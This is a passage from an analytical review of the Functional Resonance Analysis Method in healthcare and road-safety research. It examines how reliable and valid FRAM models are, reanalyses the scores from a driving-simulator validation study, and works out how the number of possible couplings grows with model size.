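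Together, these studies make it hard to single out FRAM as unusually subjective. They also give no reason to think it does better than its rivals, several of which have at least published figures that a critic can examine.

### Two purposes, two standards

Sujan and colleagues reply to this criticism by distinguishing between "computational" and "reflexive" uses of FRAM. Analysts who use it computationally assume that a reasonably objective account of the system is possible, and may quantify its variability. Sujan and colleagues agree that these analysts should produce largely similar models. Analysts who use it reflexively treat each participant's account as a partial view from one position, and interpret these accounts to bring out the tensions in the work. They may reasonably tell different stories about the same system, provided that they examine how their own assumptions shaped the story.

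The studies they discuss include examples of both. In a neurosurgical unit in southern Europe, researchers surveyed 15 staff about the variability of each function, turned the answers into probability distributions and ran a simulation to find the couplings that most needed attention. If a second team had built a different network, the simulation might have identified different couplings, and the hospital would have had good reason to ask which was right. In the reflexive study, of the surgical emergency unit in England, researchers used variability as a starting point for understanding how staff cope, without classifying it as wanted or unwanted.

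The reflexive use of the model rests on a sound idea. In the study of blood-thinning drugs, staff had their own checklists and notebooks for catching mistakes, and their colleagues often didn't know about them. Discussing the model made people aware of how their work depended on others. A somewhat different diagram might have started an equally useful conversation, so diagrams don't need to be identical for this purpose.

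But the reply covers only part of what reflexive studies do. Some of them, including the one in the surgical emergency unit, also suggest changes, and a hospital then has to decide which to pay for. If another analyst's account would have led to different suggestions, the hospital needs to know before it acts. Some disagreements are also about facts. Two accounts of a ward round may differ in emphasis and both be fair, but if one puts the nurse's wristband check before the drug is given and the other puts it afterwards, they cannot both be right about the same occasion.

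When analysts repeated their own AcciMap analysis after four weeks, only 36% of the links in the second version had appeared in the first. The accident, the list of factors and the analysts' professional background were all the same. A difference in perspective cannot easily explain that much change, and some of it was presumably inconsistency. Results for FRAM may differ, but anyone who defends differences between models as differences in perspective should first show that each analyst's perspective is fairly stable.

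The distinction would help if authors told readers which standard to apply. In *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*, Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies from engineering, human factors and health services research, and found that most were unclear about what kind of knowledge they claimed to produce. Sujan and colleagues see no hard division between the two uses, and a study can contain elements of both. An author can therefore present a model as a prompt for discussion when somebody questions it, and as a description of the system when it supports a recommendation. The criticism still applies in full to computational FRAM, and to reflexive FRAM wherever its conclusions depend on one analyst's version of the model.

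### Mixed data, several analysts and better reporting

Grabbe and colleagues recommend making models more reliable by combining documents, interviews, observation, simulation and workshops. Of the 68 healthcare studies that Luijcks and colleagues reviewed, 50 already used more than one source. Combining sources deals well with one cause of disagreement between analysts, the narrow view of any single informant. An analyst who has read the procedure, watched the work and talked to both nurses and surgeons is less likely to miss something another analyst would find.

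Collecting more data does not resolve how to interpret it. Ten more interviews at the veterinary hospital would not have determined whether bodyweight was a Precondition or a Resource. They might even have made two analysts' models differ more, by giving each analyst more candidate functions to accept or reject. The healthcare studies also derived functions from data in different ways, and Luijcks and colleagues counted ten analysis techniques. Grabbe and colleagues do not report measuring how much mixed data improves agreement between analysts, so it is only plausible that it makes the models more reliable.

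Several people could also analyse the same material and combine their results. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of Net-HARMS, found that individual participants performed poorly against an expert analysis, but that pooling the analyses of its two groups significantly improved validity. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against relying on this, because combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with correct findings. In the invented hospital example, a pooled model would keep all 14 functions and 24 couplings, making it larger than either original. The analysts could instead ask the staff about their disagreements. Six functions and 15 couplings appeared in only one model, and a nurse could confirm or correct each one.

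Better reporting is the most widely supported remedy. Slater's *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* proposes a standard tool to help practitioners apply the method more consistently, and presents it mainly as a way to get more organisations to use FRAM. Sujan and colleagues would accept a structured guideline if it kept the method flexible. Luijcks and colleagues suggest that authors use their data extraction form as a checklist, covering the scope, the sources, the route from data to functions and the treatment of variability. Only 20 of the 68 studies they reviewed reported at least one element of each of the four steps.

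A reporting standard could produce some agreement by defining terms, above all "variability". It would help more by making the remaining differences traceable. If two teams state why they divided a task as they did and which interviews support each coupling, a reader can find where their analyses diverged. Two thoroughly documented models could still differ as much as two careless ones, and the standard would not establish which was right.

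Measuring how much different analysts' models usually differ would not take very much work. McMillan spent about 40 hours turning 45 survey responses and the hospital's written procedures into a model and recommendations. Five analysts could repeat that work from the same material in about 200 hours in total, whereas data collection alone took 320 person-hours in the neurosurgery study. The comparison should include the recommendations as well as the functions, couplings and ratings, because differences between the diagrams would matter little to the hospital if all five led to the same changes on the ward.

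## What it would mean to validate a FRAM model

Researchers who say they have validated a FRAM model may mean that software found no unconnected parts in it, that staff recognised their own work in the diagram, or that later events matched it. Whoever pays for the analysis will also want to know whether it improved anything. A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on the others. One with no unconnected parts may describe work that nobody does, and an accurate one may lead to recommendations that make no difference. Grabbe and colleagues also treat validity as a matter of degree, so each extra check has to be worth the effort.

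### What software can check

Hollnagel wrote the FRAM Model Interpreter, which repeats the Visualiser's red-ring check and then runs the model to see whether the activity can take place. According to *The FRAM Model Interpreter*, a page on the official website, a run shows which potential couplings become actual under specified conditions. The Visualiser now includes a basic version of the Interpreter.

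Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, write that the Interpreter looks for unconnected aspects and functions that feed themselves, and checks the function types. A function with a Precondition, Resource, Control or Time counts as a foreground function, so it must have at least one Input and one Output. The Interpreter runs the model in cycles. It activates the entry functions on cycle 0, then works through the functions whose conditions now hold, and normally stops once all the exit functions have been active.

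A run can reveal faults that the red rings do not mark. Suppose a pharmacy will not release a drug until the ward confirms the dose, and the ward will not confirm the dose until the drug arrives. Every aspect has a partner, so the diagram looks complete, but neither function can start. The Interpreter finds such cases by tracking the status of every aspect from cycle to cycle. The basic version lets the analyst specify when a function may start, but it does not deal directly with variability such as late or imprecise Outputs, so a successful run shows that the activity can finish but not how well.

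A model checker is a program that takes a formal description of a system and a requirement, such as "nobody pours the water before the filter is in place", and searches for a state that the description allows but the requirement forbids. This covers more cases than the Interpreter, which follows one set of conditions at a time and would expose the same fault only if the analyst happened to try the right set. Grabbe and colleagues describe two studies that used model checking. Yang and Tian (2015) combined it with theorem proving to find out whether a FRAM model met safety requirements set beforehand. In 2017 Yang and colleagues applied a checker called SPIN to an air traffic management system, and the more rigorous computation made the analysis more efficient and accurate. But a checker can establish only what follows from the description. If staff sometimes skip a step that the model always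 includes, the model may pass even though the real work breaks the requirement.

Formal checking also forces the analyst to decide exactly what each coupling means. A function with two Preconditions might need both or only one, and the hexagon looks the same either way. Bots and Adriaensen (2025) built a modelling tool, the FRAMifier, that lets modellers write these conditions as logical expressions, with time operators such as "after" and "until". Slater (2025), in *Review of "Semantical Challenges in FRAM While Developing the FRAMifier"*, replies that FRAM is meant for interpreting how work varies, not for deterministic simulation, and that fixed rules could discourage exploration. Slater would keep the tool for teaching, prototype simulations and tightly bounded industrial settings. The objection makes sense for a diagram meant to get staff talking, but an analyst who claims that one late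 Output will hold up an operation has to know whether the next function needs that Output or can start without it.

### Approval by experts

Software cannot check whether a model resembles the work, so researchers ask people who know the work. Grabbe and colleagues found that researchers had mainly validated FRAM models this way, through interviews, workshops and discussions. They call the result face validity. In the neurosurgery study that Sujan and colleagues describe, a three-hour focus group checked whether the model was complete and meaningful. In a study of blood sampling at four Scottish hospitals, researchers built the model with transfusion practitioners and then verified it with the people who led governance and improvement.

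Such reviews are good at catching factual mistakes. For example, a nurse can spot a form in the diagram that the ward stopped using last year. But when the reviewers also supplied the data, their agreement mostly shows that the analyst recorded their account faithfully. If they all forgot to mention a step in the interviews, they may well not notice that it is missing from the diagram.

Experts also have trouble confirming what FRAM is supposed to reveal. The neurosurgery researchers valued their model because it gave an overall understanding that each participant had largely lacked. An anaesthetist can confirm the part about anaesthesia, but may know no more than the analyst about how a nurse's briefing affects the surgeon's next decision. Experts are therefore less reliable on the unfamiliar interactions that people often use FRAM to discover.

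Reviewers must also be able to read the diagram. In *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) consider FRAM's metaphor very appropriate for accidents in organisations, but think its diagram may do little to help people picture how an accident unfolds. Workshop participants may therefore raise no objections because they couldn't follow the lines in the diagram, even though it's also possible that the model is right.

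Evidence from outside the team makes the check harder to pass. Grabbe and colleagues cite Bridges and colleagues (2018), who drew small FRAM models from accident reports and compared them with the logic of their overall model. A team could also show reviewers a second version of the diagram with several deliberately wrong couplings. If the reviewers approved both versions, their approval of the real one would be weak evidence that it is correct.

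### Why predictions are hard to test

FRAM's own literature includes claims of some predictive power. Hollnagel wrote in 2012, in a passage that ICAO's panel quotes, that functional resonance makes "both predictability and control possible". The panel also quotes the official website, which defined an instantiation as "a prediction" of how functions can combine under given conditions. The panel itself is more cautious, and describes the aim as more predictability and control "(or at least influence)".

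According to Grabbe and colleagues, a FRAM model gives no absolute output, such as an accident rate, to compare with the real system. It supports only relative predictions, such as that if one Output becomes more variable, a certain downstream Output will too. They tested such predictions in a driving simulator. They also point out that a model has no fixed order of events, so researchers can test only an instantiation. For example, if a model's predictions came true for the night shift, researchers would still need to test the day shift separately.

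Some extended versions of FRAM do give absolute outputs. Hill and Slater attach numbers and equations to functions, and demonstrate this with a model of making tea. A 1,000-watt kettle heats 1,000 grams of water, starting at 20 °C, for 300 seconds. Each gram needs 4.184 joules to warm by one degree, so the model predicts a temperature of 20 + (1,000 × 300)/(1,000 × 4.184) = 91.7 °C. Anyone could check this with a thermometer. A real kettle loses some heat, so the water would probably be cooler, but the analyst would then correct the equation and leave the FRAM diagram unchanged. The test would mainly check the physics, which did not come from FRAM. For most hospital work, nobody has an equally accurate equation for how much one person's late check delays another's decision.

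A claim about resonance can be testable without such equations. In the noodle example, the slightly cool water, the loose lid and the short wait can each be present or absent, so a cook could prepare one bowl for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations and score its hardness from 0 to 10. Suppose a properly made bowl scores 2 and each variation alone adds 1. If the effects add up, the bowl with all three variations should score 5. A score of 8 would suggest that the variations amplify each other, and a score of 5 would count against amplification.

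This experiment is practical only because it is small. With FRAM's 12 possible ratings for each Output, three functions would have 12³ = 1,728 combinations. Grabbe and colleagues accept that testing every combination in a real system is impractical.

An accident investigator has only one accident to examine. FRAM assumes that ordinary variation is always present, even when nothing goes wrong. The investigator can therefore expect to find some late or imprecise Outputs before almost any accident, and can usually find couplings that connect them to it. To show that this combination mattered, the investigator would need to know how often it had occurred without harm. The resulting explanation may be correct, but it cannot be tested on the accident that prompted it.

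Hindsight affects other methods too, but a fault tree that attributes an accident to a broken valve is wrong if the valve turns up intact. A FRAM explanation doesn't require anything to have broken, so physical evidence can contradict it in fewer ways. Each FRAM analysis makes claims about a particular system, and these can be true or false even though FRAM itself, which Hollnagel describes as a method without a model, is neither. An analyst can make the claims testable by writing down in advance which combinations should cause trouble and which should not.

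Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, examined whether FRAM and the family of methods that includes STPA suit risk analysis. They found that these methods may make surprises less likely by improving people's understanding of the system and its risks, but that decision-makers also need other approaches. For example, a hospital might learn from FRAM that three small delays could combine. Before spending money to prevent this, the hospital would want to know how often the delays coincide and how good the evidence for that figure is.

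### Whether an analytic method needs to predict

Defenders of FRAM could reply that it does not have to predict anything. Grabbe and colleagues use Annett's 2002 distinction between analytic methods, which help people understand a system, and evaluative methods, which measure something. An analytic method might need only construct validity (a sound theoretical basis) and content validity (credibility with its users), while an evaluative method might also need predictive validity. Grabbe and colleagues count FRAM as both, because its traditional qualitative use is analytic and attempts to use it to measure or predict variability are evaluative.

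This reply covers only part of the study of blood-thinning drugs. The model had no Input for the function in which patients change their medication before surgery, because the hospital relied on patients to remember. A hospital can check this finding by finding out whether anyone reminds them, so the finding does not need predictive validity. But discussion of the model also led to a suggestion to send automated text messages. Anyone who recommends the messages is predicting that more patients will change their medication on time, and a correct description of the process does not show that they will. Annett's distinction therefore works better for individual claims than for whole methods or studies.

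Because the lower standard doesn't require a FRAM model to predict, it also depends more on FRAM's theory being sound, including the claim that ordinary variations can amplify each other. Grabbe and colleagues think analysts can generally assume construct validity if they apply the method correctly, because FRAM has a strong basis in systems theory and has become highly credible among its users. Popularity is weak evidence of validity. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, warn of "enthusiasm-based adoption without rigorous evaluation" of Safety-II, Hollnagel's view of safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

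Like FRAM, many ergonomics methods lack this evidence. None of the professional ergonomists whom Stanton and Young surveyed for *Is utility in the mind of the beholder* had documented evidence that their methods were reliable and valid. A later review of books on such methods, *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, found very little change in over 15 years. Still, researchers have tested some methods by comparing predicted errors with the errors people make. One of these methods is SHERPA, which has shown good reliability and validity in a number of studies, according to Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues.

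### Whether FRAM studies improve anything

A hospital might not mind whether FRAM can predict, as long as using it regularly led to better care. Of the five healthcare studies that Sujan and colleagues summarise, three have the entry "No data on actual improvements". The blood-sampling team proposed seven improvements, including prompt repair of label printers. Five members of the governance and improvement team then rated how much each proposal might strengthen the system. But staff and senior managers' priorities changed, and nobody fully implemented or evaluated the proposals. Research funding for the study of blood-thinning drugs didn't last long enough for a follow-up. The neurosurgery researchers did follow up their suggested changes in later studies, using the Resilience Analysis Grid, another method from the same school of thought.

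These problems are common in hospital research and don't show that FRAM's recommendations fail, but they mean that the case for FRAM rests largely on what participants and researchers thought of it. For example, the five ratings in the blood-sampling study record what insiders expected. A more direct measure would have been how often a tube contained the wrong patient's blood, the mistake the study was meant to prevent.

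The study of fluoride varnish had an obvious outcome to measure, the share of children who receive the varnish as often as advised. Official advice in Scotland is to apply it to all children twice a year, but only about 20% of two- to five-year-olds registered with an NHS dentist received it at least twice. The researchers turned their FRAM findings into a toolkit, and forty-five dentists worked through it. Early results suggest the dentists found it acceptable and useful, but the researchers paid them to take part, and the pandemic was disrupting dental services at the time.

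Sujan and colleagues, who include the study's lead author, say that without a controlled trial it is unclear whether simply interviewing dentists about the obstacles would have led to similar recommendations. The FRAM study drew on interviews, so some of its useful findings may have come from listening to dentists and nurses. A trial could give one group of practices the FRAM toolkit, give a second group recommendations taken straight from interviews, and leave a third to carry on as before. The researchers could then compare how many children in each group received two varnishes, using the monitoring data the dental service already collects.

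### FRAM and SHERPA in the same surgical unit

Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues compared FRAM with SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, by applying both to the care of deteriorating patients in the English surgical emergency unit. SHERPA dates from the 1980s and was originally meant for the nuclear industry. A SHERPA analyst divides a task into steps and asks how each might fail, using a list of errors such as omitting a check or obtaining the wrong information. For each possible failure, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely, and ways to prevent it or limit the harm.

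The two analyses treated the measurement of vital signs differently. SHERPA found that a nurse might take the measurements late or not at all because of workload, staffing or missing equipment. The FRAM analysis described how nurses weigh the scheduled time against the patient's sleep, the needs of other patients and their own workload. It also showed that a worried doctor might ask for more frequent measurements and want to hear about smaller changes.

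The two methods also led to different recommendations. Those from SHERPA concentrated on adequate staffing, training, teamwork and up-to-date procedures, and each had a clear link to a risk. Those from FRAM included shared workspaces and care plans that anticipate complications from admission onwards. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues think these could lead to wider change, but would be harder to justify to managers, and that project teams would often lack the authority to carry them out.

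It is unclear how much of this difference came from the methods. Four people took part in the SHERPA analysis, whereas the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and on workshops with 14 participants. The extra detail about nurses' decisions might have come from talking to more people, much as in the dental study. The same researcher also applied both methods, so one analysis could have influenced the other. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues call their work a critical reflection, not an independent evaluation, and do not say that either method is better.

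The comparison also did not measure whether either set of recommendations helped patients. SHERPA's results would be easier to check later, because observers could count how often nurses omitted or delayed the measurements. To check the FRAM account, observers could record how nurses weigh competing demands, but they would first have to agree on what would show that the account was wrong.

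## A driving simulator test of one model's predictions

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) presents a FRAM model of overtaking on a country road, built to compare human drivers with automated ones. Grabbe and colleagues later tested the model in a driving simulator, which went further than asking experts whether the diagram looked right. They deliberately disturbed the Output of one function and measured which other functions varied as a result.

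The model has 285 functions, 210 of them foreground functions. Disturbing them all was impractical, so the researchers chose two that affect much of the rest: how the car ahead drives and how the oncoming cars drive. They looked only for effects on functions the overtaking driver performs.

### Forty drivers, nine drives each

Each driver followed a car travelling at 80 km/h along a straight 2,500-metre road and had to overtake it before the straight ended. The oncoming cars drove at 100 km/h and left ten gaps. The first four lasted 10 seconds each, close to the shortest gap that many drivers accept, and the other six lasted 12 seconds each.

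Three of the nine drives had normal traffic and served as a reference. In three more, the car ahead repeatedly braked, accelerated and weaved. In the remaining three, the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h, which shortened the gaps to about 8.3 and 10 seconds. Each set of three consisted of a basic drive on a dry, sunny road, a drive with a truck in place of the car ahead, and a drive in fog and rain. Half of the drivers also had a countdown in the head-up display and instructions to overtake before it ran out. The countdown ended when the fourth gap had passed.

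For the erratic car ahead, the researchers examined 28 of the driver's functions. The model has couplings from that car's driving to 23 of them, so those 23 should vary and the other five should not. For the faster oncoming cars, they examined 15 functions, of which eight should vary and seven should not. The simulator measured some functions directly, for example by recording following distance or the time taken to change lanes. Drivers rated their own timing and precision on others, such as judging another car's speed, in a questionnaire after each drive.

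### Turning predictions into a score

The researchers first had to decide whether each function had varied. They used the undisturbed drives to set a limit for normal variation. Then they took the absolute difference between each driver's disturbed and undisturbed drives, and counted the function as varying if the average difference was significantly above the limit. In slides from 2023, Grabbe and colleagues give an example in which three drivers change their following distance by 4, 5 and 6 metres, an average of 5, and the limit is 4. With enough drivers, such a result would count as variation.

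The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which sorts yes-or-no predictions into four groups. A hit (H) is a function that the model predicted would vary and that did. A false alarm (FA) is one that should have varied but stayed steady. A miss (M) varied although the model gave no reason for it to, and a correct rejection (CR) stayed steady as predicted. Grabbe and colleagues calculated three percentages from these counts:

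- accuracy = (H + CR)/(H + FA + M + CR), the share of all predictions that were right
- hit rate = H/(H + M), the share of the functions that varied for which the model had predicted it
- correct rejection rate = CR/(FA + CR), the share of the steady functions for which the model had predicted it

They treated the model as predictively valid for a scenario if both accuracy and hit rate reached 70%. The correct rejection rate did not have to reach this threshold. The 70% figure comes from a review of 25 studies of incident coding, in which it was the lowest level of agreement that researchers had accepted. It is an odd standard to borrow, because the value of a correct prediction depends on how many functions would have varied anyway.

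### The basic scenario without a countdown

| Disturbance | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic car ahead | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Faster oncoming cars | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For the car ahead, accuracy was (22 + 0)/28, or 79%, and the hit rate was 22/27, or 81%, so the model passed. The correct rejection rate was 0%, but it was based on the only function that had stayed steady. For the oncoming cars, accuracy was (5 + 3)/15, or 53%, the hit rate was 56%, and the correct rejection rate was 50%, so the model failed.

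The 79% is high in large part because almost everything varied. When the car ahead drove erratically, 22 of the 23 functions the model predicted would vary did so, but so did all five it predicted would not. With the faster oncoming cars, five of the eight functions predicted to vary did so (63%), as did four of the seven others (57%). In both cases, the model's prediction for a function would have been almost no help in guessing whether it varied.

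The Matthews correlation coefficient, which the 2023 study of accident analysis methods used, expresses this in one number. It is (H × CR − FA × M)/√((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)), and guessing gives about 0. Grabbe and colleagues do not report it, but their published counts give (22 × 0 − 1 × 5)/√(23 × 27 × 1 × 5), or about −0.09, for the car ahead and (5 × 3 − 3 × 4)/√(8 × 9 × 6 × 7), or about 0.05, for the oncoming cars.

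By the same counts, simply predicting that every function would vary, without a model, would have been right for 27 of 28 functions (96%) with the erratic car ahead and for 9 of 15 (60%) with the faster oncoming cars. Both results are more accurate than the model's. In the first case, the prediction would also have passed the researchers' test of validity, with a hit rate of 100%.

These figures don't prove that the model is worthless. With the car ahead, the correlation depends heavily on the one function that stayed steady. If that function had been among the five the model expected to stay steady, the coefficient would have been 0.41 instead of −0.09. The result for the oncoming cars is more informative because the predictions were more evenly split, but it covers only 15 functions.

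Grabbe and colleagues considered the Matthews coefficient but preferred accuracy. They argued that good validity scores are harder to achieve for methods with a wide scope, so a harsh measure would put a large model at a disadvantage. They also argued that hits should count for more than correct rejections, because practical limits on the test meant it could identify many more hits. They added that accuracy seemed more suitable "to obtain a high validity score".

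Neither reason is convincing. A more lenient measure does not make a broad model's predictions more informative, though such a model may deserve some patience. Accuracy is especially misleading when one kind of answer dominates a test, as the researchers acknowledge. They reported the other two percentages for that reason and published the result for every function, so readers can see the problem and recalculate the scores.

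Grabbe's later thesis, *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (2024), offers a better argument for favouring hits. Grabbe argues that a missed effect could be an overlooked danger, whereas a false alarm has only minor consequences. This is reasonable for a first search for hazards, but predicting that everything will vary also avoids missing any effects, and it gives a safety team no idea where to look first.

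### A truck, bad weather and a countdown

The researchers kept the same predictions for the truck, the fog and rain, and the drivers with a countdown. The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of predicting that everything varies, which can be calculated from the published result for each function.

| Drive | Car ahead: model | Car ahead: everything varies | Oncoming cars: model | Oncoming cars: everything varies |
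|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 96% | 53% | 60% |
| Truck | 75% | 79% | 27% | 47% |
| Fog and rain | 64% | 82% | 53% | 87% |
| Basic, countdown | 79% | 89% | 47% | 53% |
| Truck, countdown | 79% | 89% | 67% | 73% |
| Fog and rain, countdown | 68% | 71% | 53% | 33% |

The model did worse than the blanket prediction in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its Matthews coefficient ranged from −0.46 to 0.34. The lowest value was for the oncoming cars with a truck ahead and no countdown, and the highest was for the same drive with a countdown. Predictions and results were not strongly linked in any condition.

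Grabbe and colleagues concluded that the model's predictions do not generalise, mainly because the results for individual functions changed so much. For the oncoming cars, accuracy was 53% both on a dry road and in fog and rain, but four of the 15 functions changed group in the fog and rain, and eight changed group with the truck. Adding the countdown changed the results for two of the 28 functions in the basic drive with an erratic car ahead, and for ten of the 15 when the oncoming cars were faster and a truck was ahead.

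The researchers do not find this surprising, since new conditions create a new instantiation. They expect the same problem if the driver has an assistance system. For example, a driver may change lanes without signalling, and a lane-keeping system may treat this as drifting and steer back. They think the model would need to be adapted before it could validly predict the effects.

The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion, though it may be right. Nobody repeated a drive under identical conditions, so the results can't show how many functions would have changed groups anyway. The 20 drivers with a countdown were also different people from the 20 without one, which could account for some of the changes.

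### Weaknesses in the test

The most serious weakness is the limit for normal variation. Grabbe and colleagues say they derived it from a 95% confidence interval, and they compare it to the normal ranges that doctors use for blood pressure. But a confidence interval usually describes how precisely researchers know an average, and it narrows as they add people. A medical normal range doesn't narrow in this way, because it covers most individuals. If 20 drivers' following distances had a standard deviation of 10 metres, the confidence interval for their average would extend about 4.7 metres to either side, and a normal range about 19.6 metres.

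If the researchers used the narrower version, as their description suggests, the test would find variation too easily. Suppose that each driver's own distance has a standard deviation of 7 metres across undisturbed drives. Two such drives by the same person would then differ by an average of 2 × 7/√π, or about 7.9 metres. This is well above 4.7 metres, so the function would usually count as having varied even without a disturbance. This bias could explain why so many functions counted as having varied when the model predicted they would not. It would also have made some predictions of variation appear correct when they were not.

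Repeating the undisturbed drives would have shown how much people vary without any disturbance. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledged this but thought nine drives were already a lot to ask of each person.

The questionnaire scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers scored timing from 1 to 7 in steps of two, with an early judgement lowest, then a punctual one, then a late one, and a missing one highest. For precision, they gave a precise judgement 1, an acceptable one 4 and an imprecise one 7. They then multiplied the two numbers. A judgement that came too early and was imprecise therefore scored 7, the same as one that was precise but did not come at all, so a driver who went from one to the other would show no change. The drivers may also have misjudged their own performance. Grabbe and colleagues reply that the model's scores were similar for rated and recorded functions, but this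 is weak reassurance if the limit made both kinds appear to vary too often.

The countdown did not make drivers feel hurried. Drivers with a countdown reported slightly less time pressure than those without one, averaging 3.5 and 3.2 respectively on a scale from 1 (very strong) to 5 (very weak). The researchers suggest that this was because running out of time had no consequences. Almost all the drivers with a countdown did overtake before it ended, as intended, so the comparison may still show what happens when drivers have to use the shorter gaps, but it provides little evidence about the effects of stress.

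An experimenter also cannot change one function and hold all the others constant. A driver who sees the car ahead weaving may suspect that its driver is drunk and become anxious, which could affect judgements that have no direct coupling to that car's movements. The disturbance can also be too strong or too weak. Weaving and abrupt braking are hardly the ordinary variability that FRAM describes, while an extra 20 km/h among oncoming cars may be too subtle to affect some functions that are coupled to their speed. Grabbe and colleagues say that a proper test would try several strengths of disturbance for each function.

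The experiment also tested couplings one at a time. An Output might change only when several upstream functions vary together, so a false alarm does not prove that a coupling is wrong. Good scores would have shown that the model's individual couplings were sound, but not that functional resonance occurs.

### Evidence against the model

Some of the errors are hard to blame on the test. When the car ahead drove erratically, the driver's compliance with the speed limit varied in all six conditions, which the model did not predict. The simulator measured compliance directly, as the difference between the driver's speed and the limit over the whole manoeuvre. This measure stayed steady in three of the six conditions with faster oncoming cars, so it does not vary in every situation. Anyone stuck behind a car that keeps braking has to slow down, so the model probably lacks a link that it needs.

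Drivers' judgement of the first oncoming car's speed also varied in all six conditions with an erratic car ahead, again contrary to the model. A driver who has to watch the car in front may have less attention for oncoming traffic. The evidence for this variation is weaker because it depends on self-ratings, but a team revising the model should at least consider adding the coupling.

The model predicted that both disturbances would affect how often drivers gave up overtaking and returned to their lane, but this did not vary in any of the 12 comparisons. This false alarm is more ambiguous, because if hardly anyone gave up in any drive, the measure had little room to change. The coupling could still matter on a real road where more drivers give up.

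Grabbe and colleagues found 13 functions in the basic scenario whose couplings needed updating, six for the car ahead and seven for the oncoming cars. They do not know whether the errors come from FRAM itself or from how they applied it. A single model is not enough to tell, and another team's model of the same manoeuvre might have done better.

### Calibrating a model

Grabbe and colleagues conclude that their procedure can calibrate a FRAM model but not validate it. Calibration here means choosing a few functions of interest, testing what they affect, and correcting the couplings based on the results. The finding about the speed limit is an example of what a team could learn this way. They consider the procedure unsuitable for final decisions about whether to approve a safety-critical design.

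One reason is the number of drives needed. The experiment took 360 drives to test disturbances in two functions. With the same design, each further function would add three drives for each of the 40 people, so disturbing each of the 210 foreground functions separately would take about 25,000 drives, without testing any combinations of disturbances.

In the thesis, Grabbe gives a more basic reason, calling FRAM models "at least partly tautological". The functions interact, so an experimenter can rarely trace an effect to one cause, and the model gives no absolute output. The word "partly" matters because some of the predictions did fail. When that happens, an analyst can change the model, but may also be able to explain the failure away as an interaction with something else.

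If a team calibrates the model by correcting 13 functions to match these 40 drivers, the model will naturally fit those drivers better. To find out whether it also predicts better, the team would have to record the model's predictions before running new drives.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the simulator experiment with another FRAM model. Grabbe's thesis checks the overtaking model in a different way, by comparing its behaviour with what one would reasonably expect. Grabbe calculated the total variability for five versions of the manoeuvre. In one, people drove all the cars. In three others, automation drove the overtaking car, the oncoming car or both. In the fifth, a person and an automated system shared control of the overtaking car.

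The version with shared control came out as the most stable and the one with two automated cars as the least, as Grabbe expected. Grabbe concluded that the model's behaviour "could not be falsified" on grounds of plausibility, and took this as further evidence that the model was trustworthy. The check has the advantage of covering the whole model, not just two functions. But it involved no new drives, and its data on human and automated performance came from the earlier study that had produced the model. Grabbe also assumed from the start that automated cars react late and adapt poorly, so adding them increased the variability in the calculation, as expected. The result gives no independent evidence that they would do so on a road.

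In *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology*, MacKinnon, Slater and colleagues (2024) modelled how a children's hospital in Manchester treated casualties of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. They gave the functions expected durations and compared the results with records for the first eight patients, three of whom went to surgery. In the model, patients reached the CT scanner after about 37 minutes, and the real average was 38. But operations took 139 minutes on average, not the expected 60.

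The close match for the scanner is weak evidence that FRAM can predict. Of the 37 minutes, 30 were an allowance for stabilising each patient, taken from earlier simulated emergencies, and most of the other times were staff estimates. The researchers also built the model after the attack, from interviews with people who had worked that night.

MacKinnon and colleagues treated the match as support for the model but the mismatch as a lesson for the hospital. The lesson was useful, and under the hospital's emergency plan a second anaesthetist now tracks the time during such operations. But a comparison interpreted this way cannot show that the model is wrong. To make it a test, the researchers would have had to say beforehand how large an error in the operating time they would blame on the model.

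## What happens as the model grows

A team that works on paper avoids the thousands of drives that a full simulator test would need, but a large model still takes more work. The team has to collect information about every function, keep the diagram readable for other people, and work out what happens when several Outputs vary together. The effort these tasks require grows at very different rates.

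### Possible couplings and combinations

If every function has one Output, that Output could attach to any of five aspects (Input, Precondition, Resource, Control or Time) of every other function. A model with *n* functions therefore has 5*n*(*n* − 1) possible couplings, or 150 for six functions. Adding one function to a model of *n* creates 10*n* more, so a seventh function would add 60 and a 286th would add 2,850.

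The number of combinations of variation grows faster. Each Output has 12 possible ratings in the simple scheme, so a model with *k* foreground functions has 12ᵏ possible combinations of ratings.

Published models vary widely in size. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses six functions to describe how a company works with an AI coding agent. Luijcks and colleagues counted the functions in 104 healthcare diagrams and found an average of 22.7, with a standard deviation of 14.7. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* (Leon, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) uses 59 functions to describe how people with type 2 diabetes receive insulin as they enter hospital and return home. The overtaking model has 285 functions.

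| Model | Functions | Possible couplings | Foreground functions | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding agent | 6 | 150 | 4 | 20,736 |
| Average healthcare diagram (rounded) | 23 | 2,530 | 14 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Insulin | 59 | 17,110 | 50 | about 10⁵⁴ |
| Overtaking | 285 | 404,700 | 210 | about 10²²⁷ |

Nobody could examine the last three lists of joint states one by one, and even the first would be tedious.

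### What analysts leave out

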